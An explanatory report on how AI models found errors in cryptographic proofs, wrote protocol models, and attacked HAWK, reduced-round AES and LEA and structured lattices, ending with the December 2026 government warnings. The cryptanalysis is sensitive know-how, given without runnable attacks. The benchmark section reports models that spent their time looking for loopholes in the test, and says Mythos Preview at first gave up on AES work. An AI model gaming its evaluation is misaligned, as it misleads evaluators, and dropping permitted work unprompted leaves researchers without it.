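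The attacks did not rely on any weakness in AES. Minematsu, one of the discoverers, explained in a talk where OCB2's security proof went wrong. The proof treats OCB2 as using a component built from the block cipher, shows that this component behaves like an ideal one, and shows that OCB2 would be secure with an ideal one. But the component behaves ideally only if the mode using it obeys certain rules, and OCB2 sometimes breaks them. Each step looks reasonable on its own, and experts missed the error in combining them for 14 years. The discoverers proposed repairs with new proofs, and their attacks do not work on the related modes OCB1 and OCB3. In 2023, however, a smaller gap was found in the proof of OCB3. The gap matters when a program uses OCB3 with unusually short nonces (the values that must differ for each message).

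### AI as a reader of proofs

In mid-2025, language models were poor at this kind of reasoning. *AICrypto* (2025) gave models exam questions that required security proofs. One question asked for a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. Several models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, offered constructions such as writing the string twice, which fails because anyone can recognize the output by comparing its two halves.

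By February 2026, a Google model had found an error that specialists had missed. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how an internal version of Gemini reviewed a preprint by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev. The preprint described a SNARG, a short certificate that lets anyone check a claim without redoing the work behind it, and based its security on a lattice problem. If correct, the result would have been a major theoretical advance. Woodruff and colleagues prompted the model to write a review, check it for mistakes and invented claims, revise it, and then repeat the process.

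The model found a mismatch between a definition and a construction in the preprint. The definition required two short digests of a proof to be identical for every choice of random values, but the construction made them identical only with high probability. The rest of the argument relied on the stronger requirement, so a forger might look for the rare random values that made the digests differ and use them to certify a false statement. Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, confirmed that the main theorem did not follow, and said the model's output also included other, less relevant points. Guan and Yogev, who are also coauthors of Google's paper, acknowledged the error and added a note to the preprint.

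This is good evidence that a model can find a subtle error, but one preprint is a poor basis for estimating how often it will. Two specialists also had to separate the important criticism from the rest.

That last step is unnecessary if the error leads to an attack that someone can run. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) asked models to break cryptographic schemes and counted an attack only if it worked again on fresh random values. One target was KINDI, a lattice-based scheme submitted to NIST's post-quantum competition. To save time, its designers left out the re-encryption check against tampering, the same check that wolfSSL had carried out only in part for ML-KEM. They had published a lemma stating that only one encrypted message could lead to any given key, which would have made the check unnecessary.

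Claude Mythos 5 found that the lemma is false. Slightly altered messages can produce the same key, and the model recovered the private key by observing how the recipient responded to such messages. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had published this before. The attack doesn't make the lattice problem any easier. NIST had eliminated KINDI early in its competition, so few people had a reason to keep reading the proof. The discovery shows that a model can now look for gaps in the proofs of old submissions that no expert has time to reread, but it doesn't show that the proofs behind ML-KEM have similar gaps.

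### AI as an author of protocol models

Most protocols never get a Tamarin model, mainly because writing one takes an expert. Several groups have tried using a language model to write one from an ordinary description of the protocol. AutoSM, which Ziyu Mao and colleagues presented in 2025, produced correct models for 10 of 18 real protocols, with a person resolving ambiguities.

*CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested nine language models on 677 cryptographic schemes in the languages of seven tools, including ProVerif and Tamarin. The best model, Claude 3.5, scored 48.7 out of 100. Most of the models could explain a formal description or fill in missing parts but had trouble writing one from scratch, translating between tools or correcting errors. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, which was also tested, date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

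MASTA, from November 2026, needs no human help. One AI agent writes the rules of the protocol, another writes the properties to check, and a third reads Tamarin's results and assigns fixes. Xiao and colleagues tested it on ten protocols and 139 altered versions of them. The change was harmless in 101 versions and introduced a flaw in the other 38. They compared MASTA with three general-purpose coding agents, scoring each from 0 to 1.

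| System | Language model | Message flow matches the experts' | Properties match the experts' | Tamarin's results match | Planted flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASTA | Qwen 3.5-plus | 0.829 | 0.699 | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0.615 | 0.586 | 0.534 | 0.961 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 | 0.724 | 0.643 | 0.594 | 0.753 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.5-plus | 0.762 | 0.430 | 0.526 | 0.866 |

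MASTA caught every planted flaw, at an average of 21 minutes per protocol. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a flaw counted as caught if Tamarin rejected at least one property that the flaw should violate, and a badly written model can fail the same property for an unrelated reason. The results suggest that this could happen, since even on the unaltered protocols, MASTA's models often led Tamarin to a different verdict from the experts' models, or to a suspiciously short proof. The test also left out any protocol that took Tamarin more than ten minutes, and some of the experts' models may have been in the language models' training data.

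A wrong model that passes is more dangerous than one that fails. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling*, warn that a model can run without errors and yield a proof while describing the wrong protocol. If it treats a permanent key as one that the participants create afresh for each session, for example, the proof may be valid and worthless. Their system has the language model first produce a structured summary for a person to check, and ranks each item by

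priority = max(1 − evidence, 1 − consistency) × impact.

Evidence measures how directly the original description supports the item, consistency how well it fits the other items, and impact how much a mistake would change the result. An item with evidence of 0.4, consistency of 0.9 and impact of 0.9 gets a priority of 0.54, so the expert would check it well before an item that the description states outright. This shortens the expert's work but does not remove it, and experts can also leave things out, as they did with key installation in the Wi-Fi model.

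Flaws found in real products are more convincing evidence than planted ones. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) presents LL-Verifier, a system in which language models write formal models of applications and their protocols, and a separate program checks them. LL-Verifier found 35 logic flaws across 27 devices. Thirty of them were new and affected products from 23 vendors. The researchers exploited every new flaw on devices they owned and reported the flaws to the vendors. These flaws are in the rules of particular applications, not in general-purpose cryptographic protocols.

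None of these studies reports a new design flaw in a major standard such as TLS or SSH. The critical wolfSSL flaw that *Chai* found, which the maintainers confirmed and patched within hours, was a mistake in that library's code, not in the certificate standard. Specialists have spent years modeling TLS 1.3, so the easier discoveries are probably in the many protocols that nobody has paid an expert to model.

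## AI attacks on the mathematics that have been published

AI has also found weaknesses in the ciphers and hard problems that code and protocols rely on. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found faster attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES. In November, Anthropic reported a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. None of these attacks works against a system in use, but some of the reasons are more reassuring than others.

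### HAWK

HAWK's designers entered it in a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signatures. Its main attraction was its short keys and signatures. Its security relies on the difficulty of finding the transformation between two descriptions of the same lattice, a grid of points. On May 14, 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST chose HAWK as one of nine candidates for the third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

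Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make the private key much easier to find, but they knew of no such symmetry that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview found one. Finding, developing and testing the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for access to its models.

| Version | Expected cost of finding a key before | Cost with the new attack | Bits lost |
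|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 |

The estimates for the two larger versions come from *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), which counts operations of single logic gates. Anthropic measured HAWK-256 differently, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the other two.

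For HAWK-256, the loss of 26 bits means that the attack needs about 67 million times fewer operations. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's program takes an average of three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. If each operation took equally long, the old attack would have taken about 28,000 years on the same server.

HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 only as a target for cryptanalysts. The two versions they proposed for use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, are still far too hard to break in practice. But HAWK-512 no longer meets NIST's lowest security level, which requires an attack to take about as much computation as a search for a 128-bit AES key, which NIST estimates at 2^143 gate operations. HAWK-1024 was supposed to match 256-bit AES, at 2^272 operations, but now falls short of 192-bit AES.

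The attack still takes exponential time, so longer keys would have restored the lost security, but HAWK's team concluded that doubling the parameters would make the scheme uncompetitive. HAWK-1024 already needed about as much space for a key and a signature as ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, which NIST had already standardized, according to a summary of NIST's mailing list by Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells security assessments.

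Anthropic sent HAWK's designers the attack in June, so they had weeks to consider it before they withdrew HAWK on July 29, about 17 hours after the public announcement. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn.

HAWK's failure resembles SIKE's in that much of the necessary mathematics was already in print, and the attackers had to see how it applied. A model trained on most of the literature that can try many combinations of known results should be good at this, and Mythos Preview may not be the only one that is. According to Qtonic Quantum, another researcher on the mailing list used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a weaker attack on HAWK by a different mathematical route, and disclosed it in a draft dated July 17.

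### Shortened versions of AES, LEA and Serpent

Anthropic's other July results concern symmetric ciphers with some of their rounds removed.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | What the best earlier attack needed | What Mythos Preview's attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^105 chosen messages | As many messages, but 200 to 800 times less computing time |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations | Fewer than 2^30 messages and under an hour on a desktop computer |
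| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | More than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions | An amount that Anthropic calls practical but does not specify |

The AES attack requires the key holder to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, all with the same key. At 10^18 messages a second, that would take about 1.3 million years. The attack recovers the key to a seven-round version of AES that nobody uses. A speedup of 200 to 800 times reduces the work by about 8 to 10 bits, and Fluri and colleagues list the best earlier attack on seven rounds at 2^99 operations.

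Reduced-round attacks are useful because the work they require rises quickly with each round. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks take about 2^16 operations for five rounds of AES, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. The sixth round adds 24 bits of difficulty and the seventh adds 60. Mythos Preview reduced the work needed to attack seven rounds but did not extend the attack to an eighth, so AES-128 still has a three-round margin over this attack. A practical attack on seven rounds, or a new kind of attack on eight or nine, would be much more worrying than another 10-bit improvement.

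The number of rounds an attack reaches is only a rough measure of a cipher's safety, because ciphers differ in how much each round does and how many extra rounds their designers added as a reserve. The best attacks that Fluri and colleagues list reach 7 of the 20 rounds of ChaCha, a cipher common on phones, but 29 of the 31 rounds of Present-80, a cipher for small devices. Even the attack on Present-80 takes almost as long as trying every key, and it needs nearly every possible message block encrypted under the key being attacked.

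The LEA result is a larger advance than the AES one. LEA is an international standard for devices with little computing power. The new attack takes an hour on a desktop, which is at most about 2^45 simple operations. That reduces the work by a factor of 2^40 or more and makes an infeasible computation easy. The messages the attack needs would fit in 17 gigabytes. LEA still has 11 more rounds than the attack covers, and Anthropic was still working out whether the attack extends to a fourteenth round.

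AES is probably the most studied cipher, and the model improved the best attack on it by only about 10 bits. It did much better against LEA, which fewer people have studied. Human cryptanalysts have also historically had more success against less studied ciphers. Together, these results suggest that the ciphers most at risk from AI are the less famous ones in cards, sensors and industrial equipment, but two ciphers are not enough to establish this. Anthropic also found improvements of less than a factor of ten against the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, and SHA-1 is one of the most heavily attacked algorithms.

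### How much people steered the model

The researcher who worked on HAWK knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of Mythos Preview read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. The researcher mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking. Two copies developed the key idea together. One had first rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work and eventually convinced the first.

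Mythos Preview needed more encouragement to work on AES. At first it made no serious attempt, saying that nobody could improve on existing attacks against such a well-studied cipher. A researcher told it that models tend to give up because they think the problem is impossible, and it then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three substantive messages, none of which contained any mathematics. One told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, another told it to stop trying to switch to an easier cipher, and the third repeated that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit."

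The model produced the main idea after those three days and several hundred million tokens. It refined the attack over the next few days, generating about a billion tokens in all, again at a cost of about $100,000.

People chose the targets, built the software around the model and persisted after its early failures. That work mattered, but none of it requires a cryptographer. A government or criminal group with access to a similar model could do the same, and $100,000 is a small sum for an intelligence agency.

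The price may understate the cost of a successful attack, because it covers only two projects that succeeded and Anthropic's post doesn't list any failed attempts. If the model had also failed against nine other schemes at the same cost each, each success would have cost about $550,000, which is still cheap compared with the salaries of a specialist team.

### Checking takes longer than finding

A finished attack that anyone can run is easy to check. Anthropic's program for attacking HAWK takes a public key, recovers a working private key, signs a message with it and tests the signature with HAWK's reference software. According to Qtonic Quantum, a cryptographer on NIST's mailing list independently confirmed the result within about five hours. Anyone can also test the LEA attack by choosing a random key and seeing whether the program finds it.

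Nobody can run the AES attack, because it requires 2^105 messages, more than anyone can collect. Anthropic instead carried out a complete attack on a small AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key and measured individual steps of the full attack on real seven-round AES. It then used those measurements to calculate the total work the full attack would require. The model found the attack in about a week, but two researchers, neither a specialist in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Checking it and preparing the paper took several hundred hours.

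Specialists would have been faster, but there are few of them, and models can produce plausible arguments more quickly than any group of people can read them. Such claims are often wrong. In August 2026, Daniel Simon published what he believed was an efficient quantum method for lattice problems. Within weeks, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that the algorithm could not work and that no change to his analysis would fix it, as *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) explains.

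Participants in the HAWK discussion suggested that anyone announcing an AI-generated attack should supply either a machine-checkable proof or a program that works on a smaller version of the target. This would move most of the work of checking from readers to the person making the claim. Defenders would still face a difficult choice whenever someone announces a serious attack without either, since the claim might be true and could take a month to check.

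### How often models succeed

*CryptanalysisBench*, in which a model found the error in KINDI's security proof, measures how often models break schemes, which individual successes don't show. Fluri and colleagues assembled 191 tasks, most of them based on schemes that NIST considered in four competitions but did not choose. A model receives a scheme's source code and writes a program to attack it. The secret keys are on a separate system, which responds only to queries that the rules allow.

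Some tasks have only two possible answers, such as which of two messages was encrypted, so a program could pass by luck. On those tasks it has to be right in at least 17 of 20 trials, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

Of the schemes, 49 already had a published practical attack. The other 142 had no known attack fast enough to run in the test. Each of these 142 came in a full-strength version and up to three weakened ones, with fewer rounds or smaller keys. Five models made two attempts at each task, and one success was enough for the task to be counted as solved.

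| Model | Schemes with known attacks | Easy weakened versions | Medium | Hard | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

Mythos 5 is an update of Mythos Preview. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, the weakest of the five models tested, and it still broke 32 of the 49 schemes in the first column.

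The last column is less alarming than it looks, because most of the successful attacks in this test of cryptanalysis did not exploit a weakness in the mathematics. Together the models defeated 14 schemes at full strength. In ten cases they exploited a mistake in the reference program, and in two the specification omitted something important. Only two schemes, KINDI and SpoC, had a real flaw in their design.

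SpoC is a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages on small devices. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that its 128-bit version mishandles empty messages, so an attacker can recover the whole key after two requests. Earlier researchers had published attacks only on shortened versions, or on another version using a great deal of data. Anyone patient enough could have noticed the flaw, but NIST had not selected SpoC, and few cryptanalysts study a scheme that nobody plans to use.

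Since the attacks in the first column are public, a model may reproduce them from its training data. To test this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The best attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attack applies when someone uses the same secret with many different public values, and it becomes harder as the number of values falls. Mythos 5 and an older model, Opus 4.7, succeeded with 25 values, whereas the simpler of the two published methods needs about 109. No model found the other, more powerful method. The models therefore did more than reproduce known attacks, but they did not match the best human work.

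The models also failed in ways that more computing time or better software might fix. On most of the unsolved tasks with known attacks, the model identified the right weakness but ran out of time while trying to write a program to exploit it. No model carried out the attack on SIKE, although the method had been public since 2022. Models often gave the problem to a general-purpose solver that never finished. When they decided that a full-strength scheme was secure, most spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test.

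The benchmark counts only attacks that run to completion, so it would not count Anthropic's AES result. Its scores measure how well models break weak or neglected schemes. None of the 14 schemes that models broke at full strength is a widely used standard.

### The November lattice papers

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four lattice papers that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. The most important describes a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, the kind used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the American government on November 16. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) points out that the four papers are separate from the unpublished findings that prompted official warnings in December.

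Much more depends on these lattices than on HAWK. According to Ryan's (2026) Trail of Bits guide, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, most web browsers and servers support ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day. The assessment describes an attack that is a major theoretical advance but is far slower against the current standards than the attacks cryptographers already had. The advance is in how running time grows as lattices get larger, so the attack can still be slower at the sizes the standards use.

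Before this, the best attacks on these problems took exponential time. If an attack takes 2^n steps, doubling n squares the attacker's work. This is the steep growth that makes a longer key such a good bargain for the defender. At the other extreme is polynomial time, such as n^3, where doubling n makes the attack only eight times longer and no reasonable key is safe. Quasi-polynomial time is in between, but much closer to polynomial. A simple example is

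n^(log n) = 2^((log n)²),

with logarithms to base 2. For n = 256 this is 2^64, and for n = 512 it is 2^81. Doubling n multiplies the work by 2^17, or about 131,000, instead of squaring it.

A structured lattice has two sizes. The degree n is the size of each structured block, and the rank k is, roughly, the number of blocks. CIRG gives the attack's running time as

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k, and the formula leaves out less important factors. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial in n.

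ML-KEM and ML-DSA both have n = 256. If poly(k) were 1 and nothing else affected the cost, the attack would take about 2^64 quantum operations and would seriously threaten ML-KEM. But poly(k) multiplies the exponent, so a value of 16 would raise the cost to 2^(64 × 16), or 2^1024. Under assumptions that favor the attacker, CIRG estimated that attacking the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, would take far more than 2^1000 operations, whereas AES-128 has 2^128 possible keys.

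### When a faster attack costs more

An algorithm that is faster for very large inputs can be much slower for every input that anyone uses. The table compares two invented attacks. The old one takes 2^(n/2) operations, and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log n)²). Neither formula describes a real attack on a lattice.

| Size n | Old attack | New attack | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 | Old |
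| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2,000 | Old |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 | Old |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,380 | New |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^5,120 | New |

The two attacks take the same number of operations, about 2^3,200, when n is about 6,400. The new attack is better only when n is larger than that, and both become impossible at much smaller n, so a defender who uses n = 256 can ignore the new one.

A defender cannot ignore the number 20 in the formula. If someone improved the new attack until the 20 became a 2, it would match the old one at n = 256. If the 20 became a 1, the attack would take 2^64 operations at that size, and a larger n would provide much less protection than before. Cryptographers can often make up for an improvement in an exponential attack by choosing somewhat longer keys. This works less well against quasi-polynomial attacks, so the result matters to cryptographers even though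 it threatens nobody's data today.

Unlike the invented example, the actual standards reach higher security levels by increasing the rank k and keeping n at 256. The computation the attack needs rises very steeply with rank, so the larger versions of ML-KEM are further from the cases where it does well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the rank the most important new piece of information in the paper. In a comment quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), he wrote that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can make the attack less sensitive to rank. CIRG advises users of the standards to choose the highest security level their application can support.

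An attacker would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Such a machine would break elliptic curves and RSA with far fewer operations than this attack requires, so returning to those older systems because of the lattice result would be a mistake for anyone worried about quantum computers.

### Why confidence fell for one kind of lattice and rose for another

A public key needs a large table of unrelated numbers to describe an unstructured lattice. In a structured lattice, the numbers follow an algebraic pattern, so a few of them determine the rest, which makes the key much smaller. A public key takes 800 bytes in ML-KEM-512, which is structured, and 9,616 bytes in the smallest version of FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme with a similar security goal.

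Cryptographers always knew that the pattern in structured lattices might help an attacker too. Before November, the best practical attacks essentially ignored it, as Ryan explains, and people estimated the lattices' security as if they were unstructured. Anthropic's algorithm exploits the pattern. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the problems behind these schemes "can no longer be considered quantumly hard," but that the attack was apparently impractical even with a full-scale quantum computer.

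In a Reuters report that Tsai quotes, Anthropic said its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA had fallen, but it still called them two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said the work would not threaten today's encryption (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*).

Confidence in unstructured lattices rose because Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the theory behind them, and its models found no better attack on them, with or without a quantum computer. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the main systems built on unstructured lattices will withstand quantum computers.

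The theoretical results are a firmer reason than the failed searches, because a failed search is only as informative as the effort behind it, and a model that cannot find an attack this year may find one next year. CIRG asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. With that information, a strong model's failure to find an attack could become a useful measure of security, much as years of unsuccessful human attacks are for AES.

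Otto reported that Anthropic had tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. CIRG expects improvements in the near future and leaves open whether these will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. CIRG's caution is more convincing, because Anthropic's attempts are weak evidence of what others will achieve over the decades these standards are supposed to last. Still, the history of hash functions is not a close guide. The first attack on SHA-1 took only 2^69 operations, which was almost feasible, whereas the computation required for this attack would have to fall by a factor of at least 2^900 before anyone could consider running it.

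### Attacks that need no quantum computer

Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. But in a footnote, CIRG mentions separate work that does concern ordinary computers, stating that recent "slightly subexponential-time attacks on structured lattices" use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in computer science. The goal is to assign true or false to each of n unknowns so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three unknowns. Trying all the possibilities takes 2^n steps. The better methods researchers knew of still took exponential time, and the hypothesis held that every method must. Many results in theoretical computer science assume it. Its refutation means that some method's exponent grows more slowly than n, though perhaps only slightly.

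CIRG's footnote gives no formula, key size or estimate of the computing resources needed for the resulting lattice attacks, so it does not justify lowering the security level of ML-KEM. As with the quantum algorithm, an improvement for very large lattices may be no use at n = 256. The attacks deserve attention mainly because they would not need a quantum computer. A practical attack would expose recorded connections protected by ML-KEM alone, but connections protected by a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve should remain secure.

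A system can remain safe despite a subexponential attack. The best factoring methods have run in far below exponential time for decades, and RSA's users have stayed safe by using much longer keys. If attacks on lattices improved in the same way, ML-KEM's keys would have to grow faster than its designers planned, but each increase would still add far more work for an attacker than for the user.

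## The weaknesses in deployed cryptography announced in December 2026

Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and on structured lattices, so other cryptographers could check how much damage the attacks did. On December 2, 2026, two days after the lattice papers, the American government announced that AI companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Nobody published an attack this time, so the public evidence consists of a few short statements from agencies and companies, and outsiders' attempts to interpret them.

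### What governments and companies announced

The NSA's notice of December 2 urged the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems, the government's classified and military networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. One reason was that AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use," as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). Edoardo Persichetti of Florida Atlantic University, who has researched mathematical cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

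The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director wrote in a calmer joint statement that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography." Late that night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice. Their two-sentence text, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), doesn't mention the discoveries.

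On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), clarified that the agencies did not mean the lattice papers. He told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, "currently in use," and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

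NIST posted a statement late the same day. According to Soghoian's summary, NIST had assessed the research that Anthropic reported, remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and would soon set earlier dates for retiring "quantum-vulnerable" algorithms. Regenscheid (2026) used that term in NIST slides from March for RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve schemes, so the term doesn't identify which of them has a new weakness.

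Anthropic and OpenAI gave the fullest account on December 5. They wrote that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses in recent months, and that these were the discoveries the government had referred to. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They also said the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

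As of December 7, when Soghoian last updated his account, no agency or AI company had named an affected algorithm. The main news since the companies' statement was a Reuters report that the NSA had stopped the labs' cryptographic research and proposed rules for any such work that continues.

### How much of this is certain

There is good evidence that the weaknesses exist. Two competing companies reported them, the NSA acted on the reports, and the NCSC called the discovery valid. But the NCSC's confirmation is not entirely independent, because Whitehouse said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. No outside cryptographer has published a check, so the public has to trust people who have seen the evidence. The attack on HAWK, by contrast, came with a program that outsiders could test within hours.

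The claim that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected comes mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said it was confident in the standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, which Soghoian takes to mean the published lattice papers. He found nothing in NIST's statement about the private disclosures. The NSA is telling the owners of the country's most sensitive networks to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster, which supports the companies' claim. It probably wouldn't do that if it knew of a serious weakness in them.

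Anthropic and OpenAI also did not say whether they had found the same weakness. They referred to "weaknesses" found "separately," the NSA to "discoveries," and Whitehouse to a single discovery. If both companies found the same weakness within a few months, a third group with similar models could probably find it too. More than one algorithm may be vulnerable if they found different weaknesses.

It is also unclear how much of the work the models did. For the attacks on HAWK and AES, Anthropic reported the computing cost and described the researchers' messages to the model. For the December findings, the companies said only that their researchers were testing unreleased models at the time.

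Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew. Anyone could have found a weakness that has always existed, and the NSA claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which counts slightly against the NSA having known, but he was speaking for an agency that had just heard of it from the NSA. There is no public evidence either way.

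### A significant threat that is not immediate and widespread

The official descriptions of the danger seem to conflict, but each has a qualification.

| Date | Who | Description of the danger | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2 | NSA | "A significant threat" | Together with quantum computing, and to systems that protect sensitive information |
| December 2 | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | A current assessment, with AI advancing rapidly |
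| December 3 | Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC | "No immediate threat" | Would remain "the domain of national security" |
| December 3 | British prime minister's office | Possibly a serious risk to encryption | Neither imminent nor pervasive |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Not "an immediate threat" | To the public |

The prime minister's view comes from The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

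The American agencies denied only that the threat is both immediate and widespread. Their denial does not rule out an attack that one or two governments could carry out today at enormous expense, a possibility pointed out by Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library. Whitehouse went further and denied that the threat is immediate at all.

A threat can also be significant without being immediate if the data must stay secret for a long time. If a working attack were 15 years away, someone buying shoes online would not need to worry, because their card would expire long before then. But by Mosca's inequality, a military command that needs ten years to replace its equipment and keeps secrets for 25 would already be 20 years too late for some of its messages. The NSA was writing to people in the military command's position, and warned them that adversaries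 already collect encrypted information to decrypt later.

Some of the NSA's urgency predates the discoveries. The agency says it had already announced post-quantum measures for the same networks on October 1. A rule requiring new purchases for these networks to use quantum-resistant algorithms takes effect on January 1, 2027, 30 days after the notice (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings and described the matter as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

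### Which algorithms are affected?

Valsorda inferred the best-known answer from a list of examples in a technical advisory that accompanied the NSA's notice. The advisory told operators to record which public-key algorithms they use and to look especially for ones the NSA does not approve. Its examples included elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521; EdDSA, a signature scheme mostly used with a close relative of Curve25519; and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about 256 bits. RSA was not among the examples. For systems that cannot yet switch to post-quantum certificates, the NSA accepted 3,072-bit RSA or P-384.

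Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that 256-bit curves recurred in the advisory's examples. He concluded that these curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a large quantum computer, and the NSA had mentioned no progress toward one.

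Ryan Hurst, another security engineer, replied in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that the NSA would have written much the same list without any discovery, because its earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi similarly argued that the NSA leaving out P-256 again is weak evidence of a new attack, because it dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms a decade ago (summarized in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, 2026).

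They are right about the list. The NSA had been omitting this algorithm for years, so omitting it again was not informative. Hurst's broader explanation is less convincing now. He argued that the agency simply expects AI to keep improving at mathematics and knows how slowly government systems change. But he wrote on December 2, when it was still possible that the lattice papers had prompted the warning. Whitehouse and the two AI companies have since confirmed a specific discovery about algorithms in use.

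It is harder to explain from the old guidance why the NSA accepted that some old systems may need 2,048-bit RSA but made no such exception for P-256. NIST rates 2,048-bit RSA at about 112 bits of security and P-256 at 128, so an agency concerned only with security ratings would have made an exception for P-256 first. But some old equipment supports nothing better than 2,048-bit RSA, so the NSA may have based its exception more on what is installed than on what is safe.

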